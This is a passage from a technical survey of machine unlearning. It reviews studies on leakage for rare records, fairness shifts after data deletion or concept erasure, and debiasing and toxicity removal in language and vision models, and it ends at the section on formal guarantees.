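| TinyImageNet | 99.98% | 12.7% | 99.97% |

The attack works best on the TinyImageNet classifier, the least useful of the three models. This classifier has memorised nearly all its training images but labels only about one new image in eight correctly, so few companies would deploy it. On CINIC-10, where the model generalises best, the attack finds about one retained image in eight. According to the paper, the attack often mistakes deleted and unseen images for retained ones, so a strict limit on false positives also rules out many correct identifications.

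## How unlearning affects minority groups' privacy and accuracy

When members of a small group ask for their data to be deleted, they may get less privacy than others do, because models tend to memorise unusual records more strongly. Deletion may also worsen predictions for group members whose data remains, because the model has fewer people like them to learn from.

### Why rare records are harder to forget

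Rare records are harder to forget because a model has to memorise them, whereas it can learn a typical record's pattern from many similar ones. The onion effect occurs for the same reason.

*Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with phone numbers in the Enron emails. The Houston area code, 713, occurs 135,307 times, while 484, the code for Allentown, occurs once. A model fine-tuned on these emails would still predict 713 if one Houston email were missing. But only one email contains 484, so a model retrained without it will differ more from the original on that email, and unlearning has more to undo.

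Auditors who choose records at random will rarely notice leakage from the email with 484. If they unlearn 1% of the emails, that email has only a 1% chance of being among them. Even if it is, its leakage will hardly change the average.

### Testing emails with rare area codes

To measure the difference, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 emails and Llama-2 7B on 50,000, then unlearned 1% of them. They compared three forget sets of equal size:

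- emails chosen at random;
- the same emails, with the area code in each changed to the rarest one in the data;
- real emails with the least common area codes.

The altered emails differ from the random ones only in their area codes, so any extra leakage must come from the codes. The real emails with rare codes better reflect the risk in practice, but they may be unusual in other ways.

A "minority" here is any set of records that share an uncommon value. The team ran similar tests with email domains and with the year of judgment in European Court of Human Rights cases. None of these attributes defines a demographic group, so the experiments support the general point about rare records but don't measure the risk to any ethnic or social group.

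The team tested seven unlearning methods and gave each about as much computation as ten training passes over the forget set. SCRUB trains the model to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set. Langevin unlearning continues training on the retain set with random noise added to each update, and the developer must have trained the original model with noise in the same way. Another method retrains only the last few layers.

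The table shows results for GPT-2 under the Min-K% Prob attack. The scores are a sign-reversed version of MUSE's PrivLeak, so a positive score means the attack still finds more signs of the emails in the unlearned model than in the retrained one. If the attack does no better than chance on the retrained model, a score of 0.300 corresponds to an AUC of 0.65, and 0.524 to an AUC of 0.76.

| Model | Random emails | Same emails with a rare code | Real emails with rare codes |
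|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.300 | 0.447 | 0.524 |
| SCRUB | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.527 |
| Random labels | 0.258 | 0.401 | 0.447 |
| Langevin | 0.160 | 0.258 | 0.264 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.151 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| Last layers retrained | 0.092 | 0.215 | 0.223 |

Every method left more leakage for the rare codes than for random emails. The excess was at least 20% in most cases across the two models, three datasets and three attacks. An audit of random emails would therefore have understated the remaining leakage for people with unusual records.

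However, the original model already had this inequality, and most methods reduced it. Before unlearning, the real emails with rare codes scored 0.224 higher than random ones. The difference was 0.131 after retraining the last layers and 0.020 after gradient ascent. SCRUB left the difference almost unchanged because it removed almost nothing from either kind of email.

The Llama-2 results were less consistent. Gradient ascent over-forgot, scoring −0.625 for random emails and −0.517 for emails with rare codes, so the random emails stood out more. In a few cases, unlearning left rare records slightly worse off. For example, under an attack that divides a text's loss by its compressed size, the score for emails with rare codes rose from 0.067 to 0.102 after training on random labels. A difference this small could be due to chance, since the forget set had only 500 emails.

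The altered emails are also an extreme case. They all received the same rare code, so deleting them removed nearly every email that contained it. In practice, one member of a small group might have their records deleted while others' records remain, and the model would still learn something about the group from those.

Wei and colleagues recommend running all three tests and reporting the worst score. *Challenging Forgets* (2024) goes further and searches for the forget set that a method handles worst, because scores can depend on which records are randomly chosen.

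Langevin unlearning had the best balance of privacy and usefulness in Wei and colleagues' tests. Two methods in the table leaked less, but the team also counted damage to the model, measured by perplexity. Gradient ascent, for example, did about as well as Langevin on phone numbers but badly damaged the model in the email-domain test. Part of Langevin's advantage may come from the noise in the original training, before any unlearning.

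Perplexity over all emails can't show whether that noise makes the model less accurate for small groups. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (Oesterling, Ma et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which gradient clipping, a step in this kind of noisy training, conflicted with fairness between groups. A method that gives minorities more privacy could therefore give them worse predictions.

### How uneven requests change the group gap

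Deletion can also widen the group gap when a developer retrains perfectly. Suppose a clinic trains a model to predict the dose of a drug from the records of 800 people in group A and 200 in group B. People in group A need 60 mg on average and those in group B need 40 mg, but nothing in the records tells the groups apart. A model trained to minimise squared error will then predict the overall average for everyone:

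(800 × 60 + 200 × 40) / 1,000 = 56 mg

That is 4 mg away from what group A needs and 16 mg away from what group B needs. The next table shows what happens when the clinic deletes records and retrains the model. All figures are invented.

| Deleted records | Left in A and B | Predicted dose | Error for A | Error for B | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 and 200 | 56 mg | 4 | 16 | 12 |
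| A quarter of each group | 600 and 150 | 56 mg | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 150 from B | 800 and 50 | 58.8 mg | 1.2 | 18.8 | 17.6 |
| 600 from A | 200 and 200 | 50 mg | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Deleting the same share of each group changes nothing, because the mix of groups stays the same. If most deletion requests come from group B, the prediction moves towards group A and the accuracy gap between the groups widens. If most come from group A, the gap closes, but only because predictions for group A get worse.

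Real models use many features and can partly learn each group's own pattern, so the number of examples left in a group matters as well as the group's share of the data. A large group can lose most of its records and still have enough left for the model to learn from.

Nobody has good data on who asks for deletion from models. *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (De Min, Roy et al., 2025) cites a study of right-to-be-forgotten requests in which 44.4% of the requests about news websites concerned professional wrongdoing or crime. Other research suggests that wealthier and better-educated people do more to protect their privacy. If they also make most of the requests to model developers, the group that loses data may often be a privileged one.

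### Does splitting the data help or hurt?

The first empirical comparison of unlearning methods' effects on fairness came from Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*. They trained small neural networks on three datasets:

- Adult, which has 48,842 census records, to predict who earns over $50,000 a year;
- Bank, with 45,211 records, to predict which customers will take out a term deposit;
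- COMPAS, with 7,215 records, to predict which defendants will reoffend.

One study compared retraining, SISA and AmnesiacML. AmnesiacML saves the change that each training batch makes to the model's weights. To delete a record, it subtracts the changes made by every batch that contained that record. This also removes some of what the model learned from the retained records in those batches.

Zhang and colleagues deleted records either at random, only from the privileged group, or only from the unprivileged group. For one of their measures, they divided the rate of favourable predictions in the unprivileged group by the rate in the privileged group and took the ratio's distance from 1, so a score of 0 means equal rates. If a model predicts high incomes for 10% of women and 25% of men, the ratio is 0.4 and the score is 0.6.

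Randomly deleting 1% to 20% of the data had no clear effect on fairness. Deleting half of one group's records also changed fairness only slightly under retraining, and AmnesiacML gave similar results. A version of SISA that puts the records most likely to be deleted into the same shards had the best score on the ratio measure in nine of ten comparisons.

That version assumes the developer knows in advance which group will ask for deletion. Zhang and colleagues don't establish why it helped. Even before any deletion, SISA was somewhat less accurate than an ordinary model on Adult and Bank.

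Koch and Soll concluded in *No Matter How You Slice It* (2023), cited by Oesterling and colleagues, that SISA comes at the expense of minority classes. This is plausible because SISA splits the data between models. If a dataset has 100 examples of a rare class and the developer uses 20 shards, each model trains on only about five of them.

Majority voting can then widen the accuracy gap between common and rare classes. Suppose five models make independent errors, and each correctly classifies a common class 90% of the time but a rare class only 40% of the time. The majority vote is correct 99% of the time for the common class and 32% of the time for the rare one.

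The two findings can both be true because they concern different things. A minority class is a rare label, such as an uncommon disease, while Zhang and colleagues compared groups of people and measured how evenly favourable predictions were spread among them. A model that never predicts a rare disease is useless to everyone who has it, but its prediction rate is the same for men and women. Zhang and colleagues also got their best results with a special way of assigning records to shards.

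*FairSISA* found that SISA can reduce fairness in language models too. Its remedy leaves the shard models unchanged and corrects their combined predictions. It adapts an established technique that randomly changes some predictions, with different probabilities for each group, until the groups' error rates match. The paper offers three ways to do this for an ensemble and proves that one is the optimal fair predictor. The correction can equalise the error rates, but it can't restore what the models failed to learn about a small group, and the service has to know each person's group to apply it.

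### Separating missing data from a bad method

How much retraining changes fairness depends on which records are deleted. Zhang and colleagues found that it hardly changed fairness when they removed people from a group regardless of their label, which kept, for instance, the share of high earners among the remaining women about the same. De Min and colleagues found much larger effects when they deleted records with a particular combination of group and label, such as men with blond hair.

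They trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on three datasets and deleted half the images of one such combination from each. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the deleted images showed blond men. In Waterbirds, the deleted images showed waterbirds against a land background. In FairFace, the task was to estimate age, and the deleted images showed Black people in their twenties. The table gives percentage accuracy on new images of the same kind as those deleted.

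| Model | CelebA | Waterbirds | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.6 | 56.6 | 71.2 |
| Retrained | 34.4 | 49.4 | 58.7 |
| SalUn | 30.6 | 39.3 | 60.3 |
| SCRUB | 35.9 | 41.7 | 61.3 |
| L1-sparse | 30.4 | 48.8 | 69.4 |
| Retrained with reweighting | 41.3 | 51.6 | 69.6 |

SalUn finds the weights that matter most for the forget set and trains them on random labels. L1-sparse continues training on retained data while pushing many weights towards zero.

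Removing the data lowered accuracy for blond men by 6.2 percentage points, measured as the difference between the original and retrained models. SalUn lowered it by another 3.8 points. On Waterbirds, removing the data lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and SalUn lowered it by another 10.1, but these figures are rough because the forget set had fewer than 30 photographs.

On FairFace, retraining did more harm than any of the three approximate methods, possibly because those methods removed less of the deleted images' influence. The L1-sparse model still predicted the right age for 74.1% of the deleted images, compared with 57.8% for the retrained model. A method can therefore look fairer than retraining because it has kept information it should have removed.

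These losses would not show up in an average over all users. On CelebA, overall test accuracy was 95.9% both before and after retraining. Group size also matters. When De Min and colleagues deleted 90% of both the largest and smallest groups in CelebA, the largest fell from 44% of the data to 7% and lost little accuracy. The smallest, blond men, fell from 0.8% to 0.1% and lost about 20 points.

An approximate method can also disturb categories that nobody asked to delete. Tran and Woo (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness in Machine Unlearning*, removed the "truck" class from CIFAR-10 classifiers and measured how much the model's internal activity varied across the remaining classes. In a ResNet50, retraining left these differences close to the original's, but SalUn, SCRUB and training on random labels made them unstable. Accuracy on new images of the remaining classes was 78% after the random-label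 method, compared with 92% after retraining. These classes are objects, so the experiment does not directly measure effects on demographic groups, but it separates damage caused by the method from the effect of missing data.

Existing bias can also make unlearning less effective. Kwon, Kim and colleagues report this in *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* for models that have learned misleading correlations in their training data. They call one resulting failure "shortcut unlearning".

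#### Reweighting the data that remains

De Min and colleagues' remedy for the missing data is simple. During retraining, the developer draws records from a depleted group more often, so that the model sees the groups in their original proportions. The weight of each record in a group is

α = group's frequency before deletion / group's frequency after deletion

In the clinic example, group B fell from 200 records to 50 and group A kept all 800. With counts as the frequencies, each record from B gets a weight of 4 and each record from A gets a weight of 1. The model then trains as if it had 800 people from A and 200 from B, and its prediction returns to 56 mg. This is still exact unlearning because the model does not train on the deleted records.

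Reweighting restored nearly all the lost accuracy on CelebA and FairFace, but only 2.2 of the 7.2 points lost on Waterbirds. Reweighting can't replace the variety that the deleted photographs provided, and De Min and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted to the few that remained.

It may also reduce privacy, which they did not measure. TRACE, an attack that uses two versions of a model, recovered much more text from models that had made extra passes over the data. Members of a depleted group whose data remains in the training set could therefore get better predictions but become easier to identify.

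Reweighting is meant to preserve the original model's accuracy for each group, which may already have been unfair. The original CelebA model recognised blond hair in only 40.6% of blond men. Group-DRO, an alternative that gives extra weight to whichever group the model currently handles worst, raised that figure to 63.1%. De Min and colleagues prefer reweighting because group-DRO also raised accuracy on the deleted images, which makes it harder to judge whether unlearning worked, and lowered overall accuracy on FairFace from the original model's 57.2% to 51.4%.

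De Min and colleagues propose MIU for developers who can't afford to retrain. It makes the model's internal activity on the forget set less informative about each record's group and label, while training on the retained data as usual. It is also designed to preserve the original model's relation between activity and group on the retained data. Combined with reweighting, MIU scored 41.3% on CelebA, 53.7% on Waterbirds and 70.3% on FairFace, close to the reweighted retrained model. Both MIU and reweighting need a group label for every record, which many companies don't have and may not be allowed to collect.

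### How deletion can create a stereotype

Deletion can also cause a model to learn a false association. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group is right-wing. If 250 of the 500 right-wing men have their data deleted, only 250 of the remaining 750 men, or 33%, are right-wing, compared with 50% of women. A model trained on the remaining data can learn that men are less often right-wing than women, although the proportions were equal in the original data.

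Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, tested this in models that answer questions about pictures. Their benchmark, FAIRGET, has 4,000 invented people, 40,000 generated face images and about 225,000 questions and answers. They balanced age, gender and ethnicity across the faces and assigned details such as income by rule. They fine-tuned the models and applied unlearning using half of the people, then tested fairness on the other half so that memory of particular faces could not affect the result.

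The main tests deleted half of the records for one combination of a visible characteristic, such as gender or age, and a label, politics or wealth. The deleted records were of either right-wing men or adults with low net worth. The next table gives the group gap on new faces, in percentage points. The gap measures how much the model's predictions of the label depend on the visible characteristic, so 0 is ideal. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and FAUN is the team's method.

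| Model | Qwen2.5-VL, right-wing men | Qwen2.5-VL, low net worth | Idefics3, right-wing men | Idefics3, low net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.25 | 4.35 | 7.08 | 0.78 |
| Retrained | 30.42 | 17.65 | 22.00 | 12.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.24 | 7.16 | 9.12 | 1.12 |
| Random labels | 2.51 | 10.91 | 15.61 | 6.58 |
| SimNPO | 6.61 | 7.30 | 25.19 | 4.90 |
| FAUN | 0.18 | 7.10 | 1.02 | 6.35 |

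Retraining widened the gap in all four settings, in the worst case from 4.25 to 30.42 points. Nine approximate methods were also tested in each setting, and only two of the 36 results were worse than retraining, so most of the bias here comes from the deletion itself.

Weaker forgetting again explains some of the approximate methods' advantage. In the first setting, the original model gave correct details about the deleted people 74.9% of the time and the retrained model 17.2%. The model unlearned with gradient ascent had a very small gap between groups but still answered correctly 63.1% of the time. One method that trains the model to say "I don't know" reduced the gap for low net worth on Qwen2.5-VL to 0.04, but the model could then answer only 16.6% of questions about people whose data was kept, so it treated groups almost equally but was of little use to any of them.

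FAUN tries to forget the individuals without changing what the model believes about their group. It works as follows:

1. It records the model's internal activity for the training data and finds the main directions in which this activity varies.
2. It averages the activity over the whole forget set. Since most of the deleted people belong to one group, the directions that stand out in this average probably represent the group.
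3. It discards those directions and uses the others to compute a shift from retained people towards each deleted person.
4. It applies these shifts to the activity for retained people while training the model to keep giving the retained people's answers.

The model thus learns to give someone else's details when its activity resembles the activity produced by a deleted person's data. The method needs no group labels. Without the step that discards the group directions, the gap in the first setting was 23.32 points, so that step accounts for most of the improvement.

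FAUN's advantage varied, however. For low net worth on Qwen2.5-VL, its gap was 7.10, hardly better than SimNPO's 7.30, and both were wider than the original model's. In the first setting, FAUN still gave correct details about deleted people 34.8% of the time, twice as often as the retrained model. It also lowered the model's score on a general test of visual perception from 1,462 to 1,249, though the other methods tested lowered it by a similar or greater amount.

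Half of one group is unlikely to request deletion while nobody else does, so the team also tried a forget set containing 10% of all the people, with three quarters from one combination and the rest spread evenly. SimNPO's gap was still 20.22 points, compared with 8.15 for FAUN, so the bias doesn't depend on every request coming from the same group.

### Deleting from a model trained to be fair

Some developers already train their models to treat groups alike, which makes deletion harder. Oesterling and colleagues studied a classifier whose training loss includes a penalty for unequal scores:

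penalty = (1/(n_A × n_B) × Σ [same outcome] × (s_i − s_j))²

The sum runs over every pair of one person i from group A and one person j from group B. The numbers n_A and n_B are the group sizes, s is the model's score for a person, and the bracket is 1 if the two people had the same true outcome and 0 otherwise.

Suppose groups A and B each have two people who repaid their loans, and the model gives those in A scores of 1 and 2 and those in B scores of 0 and 1. The four differences between an A score and a B score are 1, 0, 2 and 1. Their average is 1, and the penalty is 1. If the person with a score of 2 has their data deleted, the remaining differences are 1 and 0, so the average falls to 0.5 and the penalty to 0.25. One deletion therefore changes the comparison for everyone in the other group. Most efficient unlearning methods with mathematical guarantees assume that each record adds a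 separate term to the loss, so they can't handle such a penalty.

Oesterling and colleagues' method calculates how the deletion changes both the ordinary loss and all the affected comparisons. It then corrects the weights once, using the curvature of the loss to estimate the weights that retraining would have produced. Random noise in the training objective hides the small remaining error, which gives an (ε, δ) guarantee of the kind described earlier. The team also proves a limit on how much the unlearned model's group gap can exceed that of a fairly retrained model, and this limit shrinks as the dataset grows.

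The experiments used COMPAS, Adult and a survey of American high-school students, with records deleted at random, only from the racial minority, or only from the majority. Fairness was measured as the average gap between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates. The method closely matched retraining with the fairness penalty and was 2 to 20 times as fast. It also generally kept the gap smaller than ordinary unlearning methods did.

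Most of that advantage comes from the penalty, since the ordinary methods started from models trained without it. The unlearning method itself preserves the benefit without full retraining. The guarantee applies only to simple models such as logistic regression, or to a simple final layer on top of a network trained with its own privacy protection.

Oesterling and colleagues warn that uneven deletion could lead to more uneven deletion, because people who get worse predictions have more reason to leave. They tested a fairness penalty on the Adult dataset, where the minority makes up only about 10% of the data, so deleting 10% of all records from that group removes almost everyone in it. As minority records were deleted, the gap between groups narrowed in models without the penalty, perhaps because some of those records were outliers. Models with the penalty still had a smaller gap on average,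 but their results varied widely from run to run because hardly anyone was left in the minority to compare with the majority.

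## Biased and toxic output after content is erased

Developers also use unlearning to erase a whole group, concept or kind of content, such as nudity or hate speech. This can shift bias even without uneven deletion requests, because a model represents related concepts in similar ways. Suppressing one concept therefore affects related ones, for better or worse.

Suppose a classifier picks the closest of four captions for a photograph. Its similarity scores (invented here) are 0.30 for "young woman", 0.27 for "old woman", 0.22 for "young man" and 0.20 for "old man". If the developer removes the "young woman" caption, the classifier will call this person an old woman because that caption has the next highest score, not because it has learned anything new about old women.

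### Erasing young women from an image classifier

Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, studied this effect in three versions of CLIP, a model that converts images and text into embeddings that can be compared directly. Without training for this task, CLIP matched each face to one of four captions like those above (zero-shot classification). The test set had 19,962 CelebA photographs, just over half of them of young women, the group the team tried to make CLIP forget.

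They compared three methods:

- Prompt Erasure replaces the embedding of the "young woman" caption with zeros, so the classifier never chooses it.
- Prompt Reweighting does the same, but first mixes the erased embedding into the other three captions, with the largest share going to the most similar one.
- Refusal Vector keeps all four captions but removes one direction from every embedding, the direction from the average retained face towards the average young woman's face.

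The team measured side effects with a redistribution score:

redistribution score = (|change for young men| + |change for old women| + |change for old men|) / 3

Each change is the difference between a group's accuracy before and after erasure, in percentage points. The table gives the scores and the share of young women that CLIP still recognised after Refusal Vector. That share was zero for the other two methods.

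| CLIP version | Prompt Erasure | Prompt Reweighting | Refusal Vector | Young women still recognised after Refusal Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 24.03 | 37.62 | 21.47 | 64.30% |
| ViT-L/14 | 20.57 | 32.78 | 31.71 | 71.01% |
| ViT-B/16 | 22.18 | 37.58 | 23.55 | 68.35% |

Refusal Vector had the lowest score on ViT-B/32 but not on the other two versions, and it mostly failed to forget. Making it stronger didn't help, because at twice the normal strength it reverses the chosen direction in both the images and the captions, which restores their original similarities.

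The changes depended mainly on gender. Accuracy for old women rose by 60 to 71 points under both caption methods, while Prompt Erasure changed accuracy for young men by less than one point. In ViT-B/32, the average embeddings of young and old women had a cosine similarity of 0.945, compared with 0.885 for young women and young men. CLIP therefore separates these faces more clearly by gender than by age.

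The redistribution score counts every change as a harm, however, including improvements. The changes, averages and gaps that Haruna and colleagues report for ViT-B/32 are enough to work out each group's accuracy, in per cent:

| Group | Original | Prompt Erasure | Prompt Reweighting | Refusal Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.3 |
| Young men | 92.4 | 93.3 | 78.3 | 62.6 |
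| Old women | 25.8 | 97.0 | 95.8 | 25.9 |
| Old men | 45.4 | 45.4 | 74.2 | 11.0 |

The original CLIP recognised only about a quarter of old women, probably because it called most of the others young, a mistake it could no longer make once the "young woman" caption was removed. Prompt Reweighting has the worst redistribution score, but it narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the three remaining groups from about 67 points to 22. Refusal Vector has the best score, but it made CLIP much worse at recognising men and hardly changed its accuracy for old women.

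The clearest harm is to young women. If a company keeps using the classifier on them, the classifier will mislabel every one, most often as an old woman. Haruna and colleagues also report that Prompt Erasure widened the gap across all four groups from 73 to 97 points, but that gap includes the group whose accuracy the method reduced to zero by design.

None of the three methods changes CLIP's weights, and the experiment had no retrained model for comparison. It shows where a classifier's predictions shift when one of its possible answers is removed. Whether gradient-based unlearning would have the same effect is still an open question.

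### Removing sexual content from image generators

Bias can also come from the data that developers use for unlearning. *Fairness Implications of Machine Unlearning*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, examined text-to-image models after developers had removed sexual and other unsafe content. Some removal methods amplified existing biases by up to six times, an increase the paper traces to biased synthetic training data used during unlearning.

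For example, a developer might train a model to respond to sexual prompts with synthetic pictures of clothed people. If 90 of every 100 pictures show men, the model learns to draw clothes but also becomes more likely to draw men. To balance safety against fairness, the paper adjusts the mix of training data using Bayesian optimization, which tries one mix, measures the result and uses it to choose the next.

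The sixfold increase is the worst result, and because it is a ratio, it doesn't show how large the bias became. A gap that grew from 2 points to 12 and one that grew from 10 to 60 would both be sixfold increases. Only some methods had this effect, so removing the content doesn't inevitably cause it.

Erasure usually reduces the targeted content, even under hostile prompts. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), such prompts produced nudity in 62.3% of the original model's images, compared with 20.6% after the most effective of seven methods and 38.1% after another. Only one method, UCE, gave no protection (62.9%), and it had hardly reduced nudity under ordinary prompts either. But the protection may not last. *The Illusion of Unlearning* reports that erased concepts return when someone fine-tunes the model later, even on unrelated prompts. Neither result shows whether the people in the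 images became more or less varied.

### Unlearning as a remedy for bias

Researchers also use unlearning to reduce bias, and *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (2023) was an early example. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal, 2025) compared several methods on image classifiers. One classifier detected smiles and had trained on about 60,000 smiling women but only 10,000 smiling men. Unlearning improved its demographic parity by up to 97.37%, a measure that compares how often each group gets a given prediction. For a classifier trained on bird pictures with an artificial red patch, the best improvement was 30.28%. These results may look so different from those of the CLIP experiment because these methods target the examples behind a misleading association, while the CLIP experiment removed a whole group as a possible answer.

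CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet are two common bias tests for language models. Both compare sentences that fit a stereotype with similar sentences that contradict it. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence, so 50 is ideal.

In *Towards Transfer Unlearning*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to make GPT-2 forget hate speech against women. They used GPT-4 to identify the toxic or biased words in each sentence and unlearned only those words. Bias fell for race and religion as well as gender.

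| Type of bias | CrowS-Pairs, before | CrowS-Pairs, after | StereoSet, before | StereoSet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.40 | 56.11 | 63.14 | 61.18 |
| Race | 57.75 | 55.04 | 59.98 | 57.38 |
| Religion | 67.62 | 63.81 | 56.96 | 53.16 |

Lu and colleagues suggest that words such as "women" and "Black" have similar embeddings because both appear in texts about discrimination, so weakening one hateful association weakens others. The same kind of overlap occurred in CLIP, but here it helped. The improvements are small. The CrowS-Pairs score for religion moves in steps of about 0.95 points, which implies roughly 105 sentence pairs, so the whole fall comes from the model changing its preference in four pairs.

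*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports larger reductions from combining NPO on stereotypical sentences with ordinary training on sentences that contradict the stereotypes. This method, BiasUnlearn, lowered Llama 3 8B's overall StereoSet score from 67.69 to 51.71 with almost no loss of language ability. It also lowered the model's religion score on CrowS-Pairs, which the team had not used for training, from 74.29 to 52.38.

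Both parts of this training push the model away from stereotypes, so it can end up with the opposite bias. BiasUnlearn therefore swaps the two sets of sentences whenever a score drops below 50. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports an example of this reversal. The original model gave stereotypical completions a probability of 70.9% and their opposites 29.1%, a gap of about 0.42. An earlier unlearning method changed these figures to 0.8% and 99.2%, a gap of 0.98 in the other direction, so by this measure the bias more than doubled. Training the model directly to reduce the gap brought it down to 0.06.

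*Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (2024) reports a smaller gain, with the task-vector method lowering LLaMA-2 7B's bias score by 11.8%. All of these results come from fixed tests that did not use prompts designed to provoke bias.

Preference training that targets one bias can also make others worse, although it is not a form of unlearning. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) used direct preference optimization to reduce gender bias in three language models and tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Half of the questions are ambiguous, and the right answer to those is "unknown". Average accuracy rose in all three models, but accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell significantly in all three. Llama 3.1 also got worse on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and disability.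 *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) also found that reducing one bias can increase others, and suggests that religious bias is especially hard to separate from the rest.

### Toxic text under attack

Researchers have tested the removal of toxic language under hostile prompts and after later training. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) introduces REPO, a method that trains on prompts paired with one toxic and one harmless continuation. A small extra network is trained to classify the continuation as toxic or harmless from the model's hidden state at each token. REPO trains the model to make this classification impossible while keeping its predictions on harmless text close to the original model's. If the hidden states for toxic and harmless text match, the model's next-word predictions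 also match.

The team compared REPO with four other methods, including circuit breakers, which disrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful text. They then attacked the unlearned models in several ways:

- They searched for a hostile prefix that made the unlearned model's hidden states resemble the original's.
- They fine-tuned the unlearned model on ten toxic examples.
- They calculated the average difference between the two models' hidden states on toxic text and removed that direction from the unlearned model as it ran.

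The table shows average toxicity scores for GPT-2 Medium on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that the team had not used for unlearning. The scores come from Perspective API, an automated tool that estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic. The original model scored 0.513 without any attack.

| Method | No attack | Hostile prefix | Ten toxic examples | Direction removed |
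|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.208 | 0.294 | 0.308 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.347 | 0.377 | 0.335 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.224 | 0.660 | 0.357 | 0.315 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.389 | 0.463 | 0.525 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.393 | 0.678 | 0.335 |

REPO had the lowest toxicity in every column, and the hostile prefix had almost no effect on it. It did even better on Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning on ten toxic examples raised its toxicity score only from 0.215 to 0.257. The original Gemma scored 0.486.

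Three of the attacked GPT-2 models were more toxic than the original. This doesn't prove that unlearning made toxic output easier to elicit, because Sepahvand and colleagues did not attack the original.

One direct comparison is possible on the paired dataset used for unlearning. Without an attack, the original Gemma scored 0.208 and the NPO version 0.247. NPO therefore made Gemma slightly more toxic on that data, although it lowered the score on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.486 to 0.439.

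The hostile prefix and the removed direction each depend on internal activity from the original and the unlearned model, so the attacker needs both models' weights. Someone using an ordinary chat service could not carry out either attack in this form.

Toxicity is also different from bias. A model could produce half as many insults, but nearly all of them could be about one group. Its average toxicity score would improve even though its output became more biased against that group.

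### The missing test of bias under hostile prompts

No published experiment appears to report language models' bias scores on hostile prompts designed to elicit bias, both before and after unlearning. A few come close. Mohanty, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, gave models stigmatising and combative prompts before and after unlearning toxic data, but presented sample replies without a bias score. *Reveal and Release* (2025) reports that unlearning reduced toxicity on both "challenge" prompts and others, but it did not measure bias in this test. The BiasUnlearn team ran the bias benchmark BBQ before and after unlearning, but with ordinary questions rather than hostile prompts.

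The tools for such a test exist. *TriEval* (2026), for example, combines tests of bias and toxicity with adversarial prompts. But the choice of score matters, because unlearning may make a model refuse more often without making it less prejudiced. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) shows that BBQ's score for ambiguous questions mixes these two things:

score = c × (2p − 1)

Here c is the share of questions where the model names a group instead of answering "unknown", and p is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. The next table uses invented figures. Its last column shows the score if a hostile prompt makes the model name a group every time and p stays the same.

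| Model | Names a group (c) | Fits the stereotype (p) | Ordinary score | Score when forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 70% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Unlearned | 10% | 95% | 0.09 | 0.90 |

Unlearning made the model answer less often, which nearly halved its measured bias on the ordinary test, but the answers it does give are more biased. If a user forbids "unknown" as an answer, the model shows more than twice as much bias as it did before unlearning.

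A proper test would therefore report c and p separately. It would send the same hostile prompts to the original, unlearned and retrained models, changing only the group named in each prompt. It should include groups that the unlearning did not target, since it may affect them too. The attacker should also be able to adapt the prompts to each model, because a prompt that works on the original may fail on the unlearned version for reasons unrelated to bias.

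## Defences and what formal guarantees cover

The usual mathematical guarantee for unlearning limits residual leakage but doesn't cover an attacker who kept the model from before unlearning. Differential privacy limits leakage in both cases, but in tests it has often made models much less accurate.

### What (ε, δ)-unlearning promises

The guarantee described earlier, which keeps an unlearned model close to a retrained one, is called (ε, δ)-unlearning. For every set S of possible models, it requires that

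P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ mean a closer match, and exact unlearning is the case where both are 0. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no result can be more than about 10.5% likelier after unlearning than after retraining. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) describes the usual way to meet this standard, which is to add enough random noise to hide the remaining difference from a retrained model.

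The original model doesn't appear in this definition. Retraining satisfies it perfectly, but the retrained model still differs from the original, and two-version attacks exploit that difference.

*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) excludes such attacks from its analysis because they rely on information published before the deletion request, which the right to be forgotten does not cover. That is reasonable for anything the old model revealed by itself. In the earlier regression example, however, the deleted customer's record could be recovered only once the insurer released the retrained model.

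The guarantee also covers probabilities over many possible models, not any particular pair. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that someone can use specially made inputs to distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one, even when the two meet the definition. The concern is limited because two models retrained with different random choices would also disagree on some inputs, and an outside attacker rarely has a retrained model for comparison.

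### What differential privacy limits

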